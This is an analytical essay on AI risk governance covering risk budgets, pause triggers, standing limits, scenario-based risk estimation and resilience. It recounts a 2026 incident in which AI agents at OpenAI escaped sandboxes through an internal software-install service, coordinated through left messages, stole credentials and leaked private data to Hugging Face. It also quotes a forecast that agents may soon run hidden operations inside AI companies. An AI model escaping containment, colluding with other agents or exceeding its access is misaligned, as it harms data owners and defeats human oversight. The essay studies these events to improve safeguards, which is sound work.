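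A strict standing limit would have been more reliable than any of the triggers, because an agent on a computer with no outside connection could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had given its agents access to an internal service for installing software, which many tasks needed. That service gave them a place to leave messages and a route to the internet, so a single component undermined two safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes, and it now calls for overlapping, independent controls. The damage was only partly reversible. The companies could replace stolen credentials and rebuild machines, but an agent had already copied some private data into a public dataset.

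The case is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. People had long worried that AI systems might escape their developers' control or attack computer networks, but OpenAI did not expect the combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in. Important warnings are also much easier to pick out afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If every such incident stopped work, developers would probably start to ignore the rule or narrow their definition of a near miss. METR suggests that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious more deeply, ideally through independent researchers.

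Future warnings may also be harder to see. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected a few separate escapes and perhaps some stray notes, and was surprised by the scale and organisation of the attack. Cotra predicts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and doubts that another warning this clear will come in time. The agents in this attack made little effort to hide from people. If later agents try to hide, triggers that depend on visible mistakes will become less reliable as the systems become more dangerous.

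### A delay with no probability attached

Anthropic took a large precaution in November 2026 without waiting for an incident. ABC News reported the announcement by chief executive Dario Amodei in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had reached. So it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei gave no probability that training on schedule would have led to a catastrophe.

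*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair objection to quoting a single figure for AI in general, but it is weaker against a risk budget, whose figures apply to a particular system with particular safeguards and can fall when the developer improves those safeguards.

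Anthropic decided on the delay by judgement, rather than because a trigger required it. Outsiders can see whether training starts in January, but they can't tell whether the company has met its new standard without knowing the standard and seeing the evidence. Leaving out the probability also didn't remove the problem of choosing a number, since a critic could call six weeks as arbitrary as 40 in a million.

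The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. But Amodei's stated aim was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The estimate doesn't measure the benefit of fixing a serious weakness before the new model exists, which could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before.

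Anthropic also adopted a standing limit as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The limit applies regardless of the hazard, and an evaluator inside the company could check it fairly easily. Lifland estimates that keeping the limit the whole time AI is automating its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

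In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated 37 days for Anthropic's 14-day rule and 126 days for a 60-day rule, the shortest that Amodei suggests for legislation. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

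Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison assumes a cliff is close and the driver will get no warning. If warnings come, even a few weeks could help, though OpenAI had about six weeks after the first sighting in May and didn't use them.

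Competition limits what any one company can do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They want the option to gain time, and they give no probability of disaster. They point out that these tools don't exist yet. Until they do, there would be no mechanism for carrying out an industry-wide pause, even if a trigger required one.

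### Writing down disasters before they happen

A developer can also try to reduce the number of unknown hazards before any warning appears. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this through "dark speculation", in which teams regularly imagine detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. Decision-makers then combine the results. Each round identifies some previously unimagined events, which analysts can then include in a risk budget.

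The idea has a precedent in terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. Nobody has carried out such an attack there, but an insurer can use these details to work out which of its customers would be affected. It can't do the same for "an AI catastrophe", because the phrase doesn't include comparable details.

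Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a random loss. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ per year and cost m on average, the expected loss over t years is λtm. An analyst can't estimate m without some idea of what the events are, and that is what the scenarios provide.

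Carpenter and colleagues compare an analyst who uses this process with one who relies only on events that have already happened. Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe so far, imagined hazards carry a true risk of 60 in a million per year, and unimagined ones carry another 140. The analyst who relies only on history counts none of this risk, while the one who uses scenarios can count the 60. If the next round of speculation identifies a hazard that accounts for 15 of the 140, the imagined risk rises to 75 and the unimagined risk falls to 125. In their model, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone, under assumptions about the cost of the work that they consider reasonable.

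They also find that it helps to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, because somebody who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid may well overrate its probability. Having underwriters price the scenarios separately can reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since a frightening story may depend on a chain of very unlikely steps. Under their model, it is also better to work on several categories of risk in parallel and to write scenarios with enough causal detail to show what might have prevented the disaster.

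The process has to be repeated because estimates go out of date. In a study by the research organisation RAND, teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. But Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the model. Later models may also give more help.

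However many rounds the teams complete, they won't have an estimate of the remaining risk, and nobody knows whether it is 125 in a million. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach can't eliminate this ignorance. A slowdown in new scenarios could mean either that few hazards are left or that the writers have run out of ideas.

Two teams that list hazards independently could give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by counting how many animals appear in both of two separate catches, and the same arithmetic can be applied to lists. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which suggests that about 5 are missing. But people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably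 higher. The method also doesn't measure severity, and one missing hazard could be more dangerous than all the others combined.

### Preparing for damage from any cause

A society that can absorb a shock and recover from it doesn't need to have predicted the cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences against AI risks, of which aligning the systems themselves is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. This fits with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection to extinction forecasts. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is better protected against an AI-run cyberattack, a faulty update and a hazard nobody has described, and its managers don't need a probability for any of them.

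Resilience can reduce the risk in a budget, because the budget counts only disasters above a certain size. At a margin ratio of 4, the invented system's total risk is 300 in a million, of which 240 comes from unlisted hazards. If backup systems kept half of all the events, listed and unlisted, below that size, the total would fall to 150. Eliminating the largest listed hazard, the biological attack at 30, would lower it only to 270.

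Outsiders can test some kinds of resilience, for example by switching off an AI system during a drill to see whether a service keeps running. Planners still have to decide how long a failure to prepare for, which means judging which failures are likely. Backup systems also can't help much with a disaster from which nobody recovers, and some unlisted hazards may cause such disasters.

Society may be becoming less resilient to AI failures in the meantime. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than operators can protect against the risks. If the staff who once ran a system by hand have left, the operator may have no backup when the AI fails.

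The case for resilience also depends on how much time there is to build it. Kapoor and colleagues think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities, which would give institutions time to prepare. Cotra fears a hidden AI operation within six months, which would leave much less time and make slow institutions a weakness.

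### How triggers can fail

A developer can easily avoid a vaguely worded trigger. If a rule requires a pause after a "surprising" capability, the company can say that it wasn't surprised. The regulator could instead require the developer to forecast the model's performance before training begins, for example that it will complete fewer than 30 of 100 tasks. If it completes 45, the trigger fires whether or not the developer says it was surprised. This puts a number back into the rule, but people can check the forecast within months, unlike a reserve of 40 in a million.

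Companies can also rewrite their triggers when these become inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer and its commitment on absolute risk. A company may have good reasons for a change, but a safeguard it can revise alone protects the public less than one a regulator controls. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous training and releases, but warns that the current science of risk assessment makes disputed judgement calls unavoidable. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than judge whether a safeguard was adequate, though somebody would still have to choose the size of the cap.

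Strict triggers could discourage people from reporting problems. If a near miss automatically stops a project, its staff have a reason to call the event something else. METR's investigators faced a related difficulty because they knew that a critical report might make AI companies less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator could reduce the problem by making the penalty for hiding a near miss much worse than the consequences of reporting one.

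Pausing can also have unknown hazards. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China, and resume slowly if negotiations fail. Either course could go wrong in ways that neither has foreseen. Regulators therefore have reason to prefer precautions they can reverse, and to check the effects of those precautions as carefully as the effects of the technology.

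### Using triggers with a reserve

A regulator can use both triggers and a reserve. The reserve can offer some protection against a hazard that gives no warning. A trigger such as a near miss or a failed forecast might reveal that unknown hazards have exceeded their share of the budget, which the budget's accounts can't show.

The regulator could use that evidence to adjust the reserve. Suppose it starts with a margin ratio of 1, which puts the ceiling on known risk at 50 in a million. It raises the ratio to 2 whenever a developer has a serious near miss from a hazard that wasn't on its dated list. The ceiling would then fall to 33 in a million, and a system with a known risk of 40 in a million would have to become safer before it could continue. The developer would also have to deal with the new hazard. If OpenAI had responded to the May warning only by reducing the risk of biological attacks,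 it might have met a lower ceiling without doing anything about its sandboxes.

Triggers and standing limits might also justify a smaller reserve if they prevent some of the missing risk. Let d be the fraction they prevent. If K is known risk, r the margin ratio and T the target, the system meets the target when

K + rK(1 − d) ≤ T.

If known risk is 60 and the target is 100, d must be at least one third when the ratio is 1 and at least five sixths when it is 4. Known risk could rise to the full 100, with no reserve, only if the precautions prevented every catastrophe from a missing hazard.

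Nobody has a good estimate of d for AI. To estimate it, analysts would have to know how often unlisted hazards give a warning, how often somebody notices it and how often the response works. If each happened 80% of the time, d would be about 51%, because all three have to go right. That would be enough at a ratio of 1 but not at a ratio of 4. In the Hugging Face case, staff noticed warnings on at least three occasions before the break-in, and the response failed each time. One case can't establish a rate, but a developer asking for a smaller reserve because of its triggers should at least have to show that those triggers have stopped something before.
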